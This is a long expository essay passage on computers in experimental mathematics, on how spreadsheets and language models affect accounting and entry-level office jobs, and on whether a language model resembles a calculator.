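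Three digits did not convince Stein. The next day someone showed Feigenbaum how to program one of the laboratory's large computers, and by evening he had 4.6692 for both rules. Lucy Carruthers, a programmer, then showed him how to double the machine's precision, and the two values agreed to 11 digits.

The explanation came later, and it did not come from the calculator. In *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, Feigenbaum explains that each doubling repeats the same operation. Applying the rule twice in a row gives a new graph, and the middle of that graph contains an upside-down copy of the original hump, about 2.5 times smaller. Applying this new rule twice gives a smaller copy again. After several rounds, only the shape of the top of the hump matters. Nearly all smooth humps look like a parabola at the top, so they produce the same numbers.

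*A very brief history of universality in period doubling*, by Feigenbaum's collaborator Predrag Cvitanović, records that one journal rejected Feigenbaum's first paper, submitted in November 1976, and another rejected his second in October 1977. A third journal published both, in 1978 and 1979. Mathematicians doubted the results because they rested on numerical experiments. Oscar Lanford's *A computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjectures* (1982) supplied much of the missing proof, although Wolfram writes that a complete proof took a decade.

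An experiment by Albert Libchaber in Paris won physicists over. In 1979 he saw the period of vibrations in liquid helium double as heating pushed the helium towards turbulence. Feigenbaum's own article reports that the measurements were too coarse to give his ratio of 4.669 directly, but that they agreed with a related prediction that each new set of vibrations should be 8.2 decibels weaker than the last. The measured drops were 8.3 and 8.4 decibels. Wolfram therefore overstates the match when he writes that the helium showed exactly the ratio Feigenbaum had calculated.

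### Did it help that the machine was slow?

In Wolfram's account, the HP-65 found the early doublings quickly, but the fifth took 30 seconds and the sixth took minutes. While it was running, Feigenbaum looked over the values he already had and saw that they were closing in on a limit at a steady rate. Popular retellings often go further and credit the calculator's slowness for the discovery. In them, Feigenbaum grew tired of waiting, began to guess each next value to give the machine a better starting point, and noticed that his guesses followed a rule. There is better evidence for the waiting than for the guessing, though Wolfram's account is second-hand. He knew Feigenbaum for nearly 40 years but wrote it after Feigenbaum's death.

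Several years earlier, other researchers at Los Alamos, including Stein, had studied the same kind of rule on the laboratory's large computers. They noticed the doublings and saw that they came in the same order for different rules, but they did not find the ratio. A faster machine had not been enough, though this does not show that a slower one was better. The earlier group was interested in the order of the patterns, while Smale's question had given Feigenbaum a reason to want exact values.

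Bailey and Borwein (2015), in *Experimental computation as an ontological game changer*, raise a similar doubt about their own field. Their example is the partition number of a whole number, which is the number of ways to write it as a sum, ignoring the order. The partition number of 5 is 7. At the beginning of the twentieth century Percy MacMahon worked out by hand that the partition number of 200 is 3,972,999,029,388. Computer algebra software needed 20 minutes for the same calculation in 1991 and 0.17 seconds in 2010. Because the work was so laborious by hand, a formula was very valuable, and G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan found one. Bailey and Borwein ask whether the two mathematicians would still have found it if they had owned powerful computers. Nobody can answer that, but the formula is still useful. In 2008 Richard Crandall used a refined version to find the partition number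 of a billion in three seconds on a laptop, which the simple method could not have done.

Feigenbaum benefited from both the slow calculator and the fast computer. While he waited for the calculator, he had a short list of numbers in front of him and noticed something he had not been looking for. The large computer later gave him the extra digits he needed to tell a real match from a coincidence. Today's software gives all the digits at once, so a researcher who wants to study the short list has to decide to do it.

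### Searching for a formula on purpose

A fast machine has a clearer advantage when people can state in advance what they are looking for. The best-known example is the formula for computing isolated digits of π. Science News' *Math Lab* describes how David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found it in 1995.

Borwein and Plouffe had noticed something useful about an old formula for the natural logarithm of 2:

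log 2 = 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 2²) + 1/(3 × 2³) + 1/(4 × 2⁴) + …

This formula lets a person work out the millionth binary digit (a 0 or a 1) without working out the 999,999 before it. To find the digits after the thousandth, for example, a person multiplies every term by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which moves the binary point a thousand places to the right, so only the part after the point matters. The seventh term becomes 2⁹⁹³ ÷ 7. Its whole part can be thrown away, leaving only the remainder when 2⁹⁹³ is divided by 7. Successive powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on, and 993 is a multiple of 3, so the remainder is 1 and the term contributes 1/7. The other terms are just as easy, and ordinary computer arithmetic is accurate enough to add them up.

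Borwein and Plouffe found about 20 other constants with formulas of this kind and wondered about π. They found nothing in the published literature, and Bailey thought that if such a formula existed, somebody would have discovered it 200 or 300 years earlier. So they turned the question into a search. They calculated π and the other constants to several hundred digits. Then they ran a program by Bailey and Helaman Ferguson, a sculptor and mathematician, that looks for whole numbers by which to multiply a list of constants so that the total is zero. After months of runs with different constants, the program found a relation in the middle of the night and sent an email. The next morning they turned it into this formula, in which k runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on:

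π = the sum of 1/16ᵏ × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6))

Adding the terms for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 3.13333, 3.14142 and 3.14159 in turn. The hard part had been finding the right statement to prove, and Bailey described the proof itself as "a six-line exercise in freshman calculus".

The formula gives digits of π in base 16, which computers use, and researchers soon began checking other calculations with it. In 2002 Yasumasa Kanada calculated more than a trillion base-16 digits by another method. He then used the formula to calculate 20 digits just after the trillionth, and all 20 matched. Two random strings of that length would match about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

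Comparing numbers by computer can also catch human mistakes. Bailey and Borwein wanted to use a published identity, so they first calculated both sides, getting about −0.873 for the left and about 2.509 for the right. A search like the one for π showed that someone had copied 151 as 51. This reverses the roles in checking, since people used the machine to notice that a human's answer was wrong.

Colin Adams of Williams College and his student Eric Schoenfeld used a program called SnapPea to draw pictures that encode the space around a knot. The pictures usually look like a jumble of balls, but for one knot the balls lined up in perfectly straight chains. Adams and his students worked out that the chains revealed a completely flat surface, and proved that a whole family of knots has one. Chazottes and Monticelli (2022), in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*,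 use historical cases to argue that pictures in particular have revealed phenomena that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They also stress interaction between the user and the machine. Feigenbaum and Adams both worked this way, finding their patterns while trying one thing after another.

### Patterns that fail

The reach of computers in mathematics has grown faster than many experts expected. In 1989 the mathematician Roger Penrose suggested that people would probably never know whether ten 7s in a row occur among the digits of π. Berkeley Lab's *Experimental Mathematics* (2011) recounts that Kanada found such a string eight years later. But mathematicians want to know about every whole number, and a computer can check only finitely many of them.

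The formula x² + x + 41, which Babbage used to try out his machine, gives a small example. Its values for x = 0 to x = 39 are all prime. Anyone who checked those 40 cases by hand would feel confident that the pattern continued, but for x = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

A much longer run comes from Gauss's observation about primes. Adding up the density 1/log t from the start of the number line to x gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Mathematicians write li(x) for the estimate and π(x) for the true count, which has nothing to do with the number π. The estimate is excellent, and it always seems to be slightly too high:

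| x | True number of primes, π(x) | Amount by which li(x) is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |

By 2015 Jan Büthe had shown that the logarithmic integral, an estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high for every x up to 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that the true count must eventually overtake the estimate, and that the two then change places infinitely often. The best calculations put the first change near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is too large for any machine to reach by counting.

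Littlewood's proof also helps explain why the pattern lasts so long. On average the estimate is too high by about √x divided by log x. The error fluctuates around that average, and the fluctuations, relative to the average, can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x. This quantity is 1.3 when x is 10¹⁹ and still only 1.9 when x is 10³¹⁶. Extending a search from a million to a trillion covers a million times as many numbers but barely changes this quantity.

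Franz Mertens proposed another pattern in 1897. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers, which skips any number divisible by 4, 9 or any larger square. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. Up to 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 each add 1 (1 has no prime factors, and zero is even), while 2, 3, 5 and 7 each subtract 1, so the total is −1. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1, the total up to n lies strictly between −√n and √n. He had checked every number up to 10,000.

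In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved him wrong. They used a computer to calculate thousands of special values connected with the primes very precisely, and from these they showed that the total must exceed the limit somewhere, without finding a number where it does. Greg Hurst later checked every number up to 10¹⁶ and found that all of them obey the conjecture, so direct checking alone would still suggest that it is true.

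Both failures show a weakness in the telescope analogy. Astronomers can reasonably hope that nearby galaxies resemble distant ones, but small numbers are a poor sample of all numbers, because some effects grow too slowly to be visible in any case a computer can reach. Checking another trillion cases therefore adds much less confidence than observing another trillion galaxies would.

Searches like the one for π carry a different risk, which is that the relations they find may be coincidences. Wilf points out that large enough whole-number coefficients can bring almost any combination of constants very close to zero, so a program will always find some relation. A relation deserves attention only if its coefficients are small and it holds to many more digits than chance would allow. In 1993 Enrico Au-Yeung, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo, noticed from only five or six digits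 that a certain infinite sum seemed to equal 17π⁴/360. Jonathan Borwein suspected a coincidence and calculated the sum more accurately. The two values agreed to more than 30 digits, and others had in fact already proved them equal.

### What counts as settled

Most mathematicians respond to such failures by saying that computation can suggest results but only proof can establish them. Wilf's fourth step reflects the same view. Bailey and Jonathan Borwein challenged it, telling Science News that proof is still the ideal but should not be the only route to mathematical knowledge. They think Kanada's 20 matching digits are more secure than a theorem whose proof runs to hundreds of pages that only a few people can follow.

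The example they had in mind is Thomas Hales's long proof about the densest way to stack spheres. A committee spent four years on it and could only report that it was "99% certain". The example shows that some arguments are hard for people to check, but that does not make computed cases a better substitute for an argument. The matching digits also differ from Mertens's claim, because a calculation can settle 20 particular digits, whereas Mertens made a claim about infinitely many numbers.

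Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM, went further and argued that a conjecture with enough numerical support should become an axiom. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the solutions of a certain equation, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single straight line. Computers had confirmed this for billions of solutions, and for ten trillion by the time Borwein and Devlin wrote. Chaitin said that a physicist would accept the hypothesis. Other mathematicians told Science News that false statements had once been similarly well supported. A policy like Chaitin's could have made Mertens's conjecture an axiom before anyone disproved it. David Eisenbud, who directed a mathematics institute in Berkeley, objected that accepting the Riemann hypothesis on numerical evidence would teach nobody why it was true.

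The slogan is too simple in two ways. Computation can disprove a conjecture by finding a single counterexample, and Bailey and Borwein regard quick disproof as one of its main uses. It can also form part of a proof if its margin of error is guaranteed. In Borwein and Devlin's example, if a number is known to be whole and a calculation shows for certain that it lies between 2.5 and 3.784, it must be 3.

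Numerical evidence also affects which proofs people attempt. Lennart Carleson spent years looking for a counterexample to a conjecture of 1913 before he became convinced that there was none. He then took two or three years to prove the conjecture, and said in 1966 that being convinced had mattered most. Ben Green and Terence Tao have said that they tried to prove their theorem on evenly spaced primes only after others had gathered extensive computational evidence for it.

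Such evidence can be strong without amounting to a proof. In 1950 Giuseppe Giuga conjectured that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when it divides 1ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. For 5, the sum is 1⁴ + 2⁴ + 3⁴ + 4⁴ + 1 = 355, which 5 divides. For 4, it is 1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 1 = 37, which 4 does not divide. Bailey, Borwein and their collaborators showed that any exception must have more than 17,168 digits by working out what it would have to look like, rather than checking every smaller number. This is far beyond the 317 digits at which Gauss's estimate first fails, but Giuga's conjecture remained unproved.

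Bailey and Borwein's hardest case was a formula, found by computer search, in which an infinite sum appeared to equal 4 divided by the cube of π. They checked it to 1,500 digits in 25 minutes. In 2015 they wrote that nobody had any idea how to prove it, that it might be true "for no good reason", and that they had stopped looking. A few years later Kam Cheong Au proved it by extending Wilf and Doron Zeilberger's method for proving identities by computer.

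Wilf's essay mentioned such methods as the beginning of another role for computers, in which a mathematician would type in a hypothesis and a conclusion, press Enter and get a proof. He knew that machines could do this for a few kinds of problem, and the proof of the four-colour theorem had already relied on a computer to check its many cases. But he wrote that the road to doing it in general "remains long and uncharted".

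## Spreadsheets, clerks and accountants: what automating calculation did to jobs, 1979 to 2026

Easier calculation gave mathematicians more to investigate, but bookkeeping clerks, unlike most mathematicians, had been earning a living by adding. In 1979 VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, began to do in seconds the sums that had filled much of a clerk's day. Some writers cite the effect on employment to calm fears about AI and jobs.

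### What the spreadsheet took over

A spreadsheet is a table in which some figures depend on others. A shop owner might plan the coming year with one column for each month, showing the income from sales, the profit and the cash left in the bank. Changing the price in the plan changes all 36 figures. On paper, somebody had to rub them out and calculate them again. In VisiCalc, the user typed the formulas once, and the program recalculated the figures whenever the price changed.

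An accountant named Sneider was VisiCalc's first registered owner. He was "flabbergasted" by it, according to a transcript of the radio programme Planet Money from the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2015). The presenters said that spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but that the number of accountants rose because clients asked for more. Sneider described "the what-if game", in which clients asked what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Few clients could have afforded many such questions when each answer took a day's work.

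According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants could throw away their paper pads only when the program Lotus 1-2-3 reached the market, a few years after VisiCalc.

### The official counts

The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats Planet Money's figures that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. The US government's monthly household survey provides a check on these figures because its job titles changed little from 1983 to 2002.

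| Occupation | 1983 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970,000 | 1,592,000 | −19% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105,000 | 1,702,000 | +54% |
| Both together | 3,075,000 | 3,294,000 | +7% |
| All employed people | 100.8 million | 136.5 million | +35% |

The popular figures are about right for these years, but they don't account for growth in the whole workforce. Accounting work gained jobs, but its share of the workforce shrank. If the two occupations had grown as fast as the workforce, they would have employed about 4.16 million people in 2002, 870,000 more than they did.

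In the survey, more than 90 per cent of the clerks were women in both 1983 and 2002. Women held about 317,000 fewer clerks' jobs in 2002 than in 1983, and about 583,000 more accountants' jobs. The number of men working as accountants rose by only about 14,000. These totals do not show whether any particular clerk became an accountant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists a bachelor's degree as the usual entry requirement for accountants, and some college without a degree for clerks. In 2025 the median accountant earned $83,680 and the median clerk $50,670. A clerk who lost her job in middle age would have needed years of study to become an accountant.

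The spreadsheet was only one cause of these changes, and nobody knows how many accountants there would have been without VisiCalc. Firms were also adopting accounting programs and other office software. Over the same period, the number of typists fell by 37 per cent and the number of financial managers more than doubled.

The survey changed its occupational categories in January 2003, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* calls "a complete break in comparability". A separate official count, of jobs rather than people, puts bookkeeping and accounting clerks at 1,532,400 in 2025, which still makes them one of the larger occupations in American offices more than 45 years after VisiCalc. The Bureau expects that number to fall by 6 per cent by 2035, because software lets fewer employees do the same amount of work. It still expects about 144,100 openings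 a year, all of them to replace people who retire or change occupation.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists use the task view of work to explain why clerks and accountants fared differently. This view builds on the distinction that Autor, Levy and Murnane made in 2003 between routine and non-routine tasks. Computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems and persuading clients.

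As computers get cheaper, employers give them more of the routine work and use people for the rest. Accounting clerks spent much of their day recording transactions and checking them against bank statements. Accountants did some of that too, but they also decided how to treat unusual transactions and advised clients. Fast calculation made their advice more useful, because they could test several plans in an afternoon.

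The task view implies that employers should need fewer people in occupations made up largely of routine tasks. Economists have since found that such occupations shrank substantially in industrialised countries over four decades. Under the theory, total employment could rise or fall, depending on how much more of the service customers buy once it takes less work to provide.

### When a faster service needs more workers

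Suppose a firm's yearly accounts take 10 hours of labour to prepare, 6 for calculation and 4 for judgement and advice. A machine cuts the calculation to 1 hour, so each set of accounts now takes 5 hours. The table shows what happens to an accounting business that sold 1,000 sets before it bought the machine.

| Sets of accounts sold | Hours of calculation | Hours of other work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
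| 1,000, before the machine | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000, with the machine | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,500, with the machine | 1,500 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| 2,000, with the machine | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,500, with the machine | 2,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |

Total employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as much as before. Calculation hours rise only if customers buy more than six times as much, while hours of judgement and advice rise with any increase in sales. At 1,500 sets, the business needs 50% more accountants, although total employment has fallen by a quarter. A rising number of accountants therefore does not prove that the spreadsheet created more work than it removed.

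The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If software halved the labour needed for a task, labour were the only cost and the business passed on the whole saving, the price would halve. Employment would then grow only if purchases more than doubled, which takes an elasticity above 1. In practice the price would fall by less than half, because the business also pays for rent and computers and may keep part of the saving as profit. Purchases would still have to more than double, so the elasticity would need to be higher.

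Customers buy more of a service when its price falls if they previously wanted more than they could afford. Sneider's clients had many what-if questions that they had never been able to afford to ask, but a household that files one tax return a year will not file more because the price drops. The same condition applies to any machine that speeds up part of a service, including a language model.

### Why clerks' pay went up

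The task view implies that pay should have fallen in occupations with a lot of routine work, because employers wanted less of it, but pay did not fall consistently. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers an explanation, starting with two occupations that computers changed a great deal.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
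| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The counts differ from those in the household survey, probably because the underlying data use different definitions of the occupations, but both sources show a large fall in the number of accounting clerks.

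Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who keep track of a firm's stock. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping, the simpler part of their job, and were left mostly with finding and solving problems, which takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of theirs, calculating prices and checking goods against specifications, and were left mostly with counting, weighing and shelving.

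Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to do a particular task that not everyone can do. Their lecture on this work, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), opens by comparing a school crossing guard, who earns about $36,370 a year, with an air traffic controller, who earns $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult could learn the crossing guard's job in a day.

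Their model ranks tasks by difficulty and assumes that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that a machine does not do. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and machines can now do everything up to 0.5, except some simple physical and social tasks that need no training. In a job whose hardest task is at 0.4, only those simple tasks remain, so anyone can do it. People enter the occupation, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. In a job whose hardest task is at 0.8, the worker still needs the same expertise but no longer spends time on the automated tasks, so each worker produces and earns more. In the model, every advance in automation raises total output but leaves some workers worse off.

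To test this, they needed to know which tasks each occupation had lost and how much expertise those tasks had required. They compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. Software turned each description into numbers that represent its meaning, so they could match tasks even when the wording had changed. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as new.

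They measured expertise from the wording, treating rare words that turn up mainly in one field, such as plumbing or engineering, as a sign of specialised knowledge. The measure is crude, but occupations that score highly on it tend to pay more.

They then combined these measures with pay and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018. Relative to the average, pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost their simpler tasks, while the opposite tended to happen in those that lost their expert tasks. The amount of work had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them, whatever the tasks' difficulty.

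An occupation might shed tasks because its pay was changing, so the researchers also used the 1977 descriptions alone to calculate how each occupation's average expertise would change if every routine task disappeared. The result predicted the later changes in both expertise and pay.

This evidence covers far more than two kinds of clerk, but it has weaknesses. Autor and Thompson argue that there are fewer accounting clerks because fewer people qualify for the harder job that remains. They acknowledge another plausible reading, in which clerks became so productive that customers had as much bookkeeping as they wanted. In that case the demand condition fails, which their model rules out by assuming an elasticity above 1. The rise in pay favours their reading, since weak demand alone should have pushed pay down. But average pay can also rise when the worst-paid people leave. If five clerks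 earn $10 an hour and five earn $16, the average is $13. If three of the $10 clerks lose their jobs and nobody gets a raise, the average rises to $14.29.

The figures for inventory clerks are less certain. In the household survey, the number of stock and inventory clerks fell from 532,000 in 1983 to 463,000 in 2002. The near tripling reported in *Expertise* must therefore have happened almost entirely after 2002, or come partly from changes in which jobs the category includes. Autor and Thompson used a harmonised list of occupations to limit the effect of such changes, but some of it may remain.

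### What this predicts for language models

Autor and Thompson's argument implies that the effect of language models on each job depends on which of its tasks the models take over. In an accounting firm, new recruits enter data, check documents and draft reports, while experienced staff decide what the figures mean. If a model takes over the recruits' tasks, experienced accountants should earn more and firms should hire fewer beginners. If it takes over the judgement that takes years of training, the job should open to less qualified people and its pay should fall.

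The effect of spreadsheets on jobs was easier to forecast, because spreadsheets could do only what somebody had stated as steps. Language models handle both simple and expert tasks, and the balance between the two in each occupation is not obvious. The argument also assumes that each job keeps some work that only people can do.

The model also leaves out how people acquire expertise, because it holds each worker's level fixed. This matters for beginners, since a clerk who becomes better paid after the simple tasks disappear probably learned the job by doing those tasks. Firms that save money by no longer hiring people to do them may have fewer experts later.

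### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most often cited evidence that AI has affected beginners comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent in relative terms. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 2026 version of the payroll study puts their employment 19 per cent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace.

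The 16 per cent decline is relative to employment in less exposed work, so it does not mean that 16 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. For example, if employment grew by 10 per cent in less exposed work and fell by 8 per cent in exposed work, the exposed group would end up 16 per cent behind.

Financial Accountant's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap* concludes that experienced accountants may be well placed to benefit from AI, while people just starting out may suffer. Autor and Thompson's argument implies the same outcome if models take over the simpler tasks first.

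Other studies have not found the same decline. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, looked for it in the government's household survey in 2025 and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and total wages had risen on average in more exposed sectors, but had fallen where AI substitutes for workers more directly. The demand condition would lead us to expect mixed results, since some services sell enough extra to make up for the time saved and others do not.

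The household survey may be too small to settle the question. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* uses it to measure how often people aged 22 to 25 moved from having no job into the most exposed occupations. The rate was 2.65 per cent a month. Relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49, it changed by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The true entry rate could have fallen by more than a quarter without showing up in the survey, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the payroll study.

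Payroll records cover many more workers, but only those whose employers use the payroll company. Some economists also doubt that AI caused the declines in exposed work, even when they accept that the declines happened.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, summarise its main finding, that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall accounts for less than half of the shortfall, and the rest is growth that the earlier trend would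 have produced.

The researchers say that employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. These are percentages of a share, so an 8 per cent drop from an average of 20 per cent of advertisements would leave 18.4 per cent. The average also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which makes later years look weaker.

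The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic cut back. These explanations fit the early part of the decline, since April 2023 was only about five months after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for many firms to have reorganised around it. They fit the later part less well. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that office-based industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost an average of 191,000 a year in the three years before February 2026. It argues that a correction of pandemic hiring would not normally last that long. But the length of the decline does not show that AI caused it, and the same industries were already using other software to standardise their work.

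Official counts by occupation are less gloomy for 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, office and administrative support employment rose from 15.8 million in 2024 to 16.4 million in 2025, and computer and mathematical employment rose from 6.4 to 6.7 million. The Bureau warns that the two years are not strictly comparable, because it updated its population estimates and a government shutdown stopped the survey in October 2025. These groups also do not match the white-collar total in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Total employment then fell to 163.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 700,000 lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. A general slowdown would reduce office hiring with or without AI.

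Growth in a single occupation can mislead in the other direction. *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a claim that employment of project management specialists had grown by about 30 per cent. That category dates only from 2018, and the broader group containing it grew by less than 10 per cent. The writer suspects that much of the growth came from people whose jobs were previously counted under another title.

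Accounting firms are growing, but mostly in occupations other than accounting. CPA Trendlines' *The Fastest-Growing Jobs in Accounting Are Not Accounting Jobs* (2026) reports that American firms that do accounting for clients have added 3,930 accountants and auditors since 2021, compared with 12,250 sales representatives and 11,140 financial managers.

The spreadsheet era also had missing jobs when measured against a trend. Between 1983 and 2002, for example, the combined employment of clerks and accountants grew by 219,000, which was 870,000 less than if it had kept pace with the rest of the workforce. By contrast, white-collar employment as a whole has now shrunk outright in less than four years.

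## Is a language model like a calculator?

The history of calculators and spreadsheets is a good guide to the effects of large language models only if the models are similar enough to those tools. Since 2023 many people have called language models "calculators for words."

### Where the phrase came from

The programmer Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, used the comparison modestly, as advice on how to use ChatGPT, which had been out for four months. He thought it was a mistake to use it as a search engine, because it sometimes invented facts. He suggested pasting in a text and asking for an operation on it, such as a summary, a list of the facts it contained or a punchier version.

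Two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told students at Keio University in Tokyo that the new tool was "sort of like a calculator for words", and that teaching and evaluation would have to change (Japan Times, 2023). *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, quotes another 2023 remark in which Altman recalled that schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and called AI "a more extreme version of that". Altman used the comparison to predict that schools would cope, whereas Willison had used it to tell people what to use the tool for.

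The phrase then spread to people who weren't selling AI. *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) describes an education panel at which a presenter asked what the big deal was, since generative AI was like a calculator and "just a tool". Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, gave five reasons for rejecting the comparison. Five days later an astronomer replied with a blog post, *The Calculator Moment* (2025). The following month, Public Accountant's *Actually, AI is a 'word calculator'* (2025) defended the phrase on other grounds and partly credited Altman with making it popular.

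The astronomer's defence is the most useful, because it limits the comparison to what life was like before and after the pocket calculator and leaves out how calculators work. Two machines can indeed affect people in similar ways and have nothing in common inside. But Mary Hesse's test for analogies still applies, so a difference between the machines matters if it affects whatever made the calculator fairly harmless. Five features of the calculator plausibly did that:

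1. The machine carries out a procedure that the user has chosen.
2. Its answers are reliable, and its errors are easy to define.
3. The user must understand the problem to use it.
4. The range of tasks it can do stays fixed.
5. People can move to work that the machine cannot do.

### One chemistry question with both tools

Suppose an exam like Fortnow's asks for the pH, a measure of acidity, of vinegar that contains 50 grams of acetic acid per litre. To find it, a chemist takes the logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre (a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles) and reverses the sign.

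Acetic acid is a weak acid, so few of its molecules release a hydrogen ion. For a weak acid, the concentration of hydrogen ions is roughly the square root of K × c, where c is the concentration of the acid and K is a constant the student can look up, which is 0.000018 for acetic acid.

| Step | With a calculator | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to convert grams to moles, at 60 grams per mole | Student | Model |
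| 50 ÷ 60 = 0.833 | Calculator | Model |
| Recognise a weak acid and choose the formula | Student | Model |
| √(0.000018 × 0.833) = 0.00387 | Calculator | Model |
| −log 0.00387 = 2.41 | Calculator | Model |
| Explain why the answer makes sense | Student | Model |

Suppose a student calculating the pH of vinegar forgets that acetic acid is weak. The student will assume that every molecule releases a hydrogen ion and take the logarithm of the acid's concentration, 0.833 moles per litre. The calculator does the arithmetic correctly, but the resulting pH of 0.08 would mean more than 200 times as many hydrogen ions as vinegar contains. A student who copies the question into a current language model gets the correct pH of 2.41 and a clear account of weak acids, without needing to know that weak acids exist.

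### Who chooses the procedure

Voinea and colleagues divide any use of a learning tool into three stages: input, transformation and output. A calculator automates only the transformation. Friends splitting a restaurant bill can use it to add and divide, but they have to decide which numbers to add and why to divide. A language model can work at all three stages by proposing how to frame a task, doing the work and interpreting the result. Students could always get somebody else to frame a problem for them, but a calculator could not do it.

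In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) writes that a person adding with a calculator needs to know the numbers, the operation and how to work the machine. By contrast, Guest writes, people who use a chatbot contribute only what they type into it.

That claim is too strong, because what people type varies a great deal. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a summary has chosen the operation, as Willison recommended. Jackson knows a software engineer who works alone and spends all day laying out ideas to a language model and getting suggestions. Jackson also lists uses that leave the student in charge, such as asking the model to criticise a solution the student wrote by hand or to argue against it.

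So a calculator user has to do the choosing but a language model user does not, and Jackson's own course suggests that many people will avoid it if they can. In autumn 2025 Jackson and colleagues put language models at the centre of an undergraduate software class at MIT. For one assignment they recommended a tool that let students control which files the model worked from, and they warned against more automatic tools such as Cursor. Almost 80 per cent of the students seem to have used an automatic tool anyway. It altered and broke the framework underneath their programs, and they apparently did not notice. The teachers also handed out the marking criteria and suggested that students have a model check their projects against them. Very few did, although their grades depended on the criteria. Jackson wrote this account before analysing the data, and it covers one class at one university, so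 it is an informed impression and not a measurement.

Language models also fill gaps in a request, whereas a calculator with a missing number shows an error or waits. If a programmer asks for a feature that lets people see their friends' posts, the model will correctly assume that friendship goes both ways and that people may see their own posts, even if the instructions imply otherwise. Jackson finds this very useful, but warns that models often fill gaps wrongly.

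### Reliable answers and recognisable errors

Andy Baio objected to Willison's phrase because a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input and a language model does not. Willison accepted this, but repeatability matters less than it seems to. The rigged calculator in the experiments by LaCour and colleagues was repeatable but wrong, and two differently worded explanations of weak acids can both be right.

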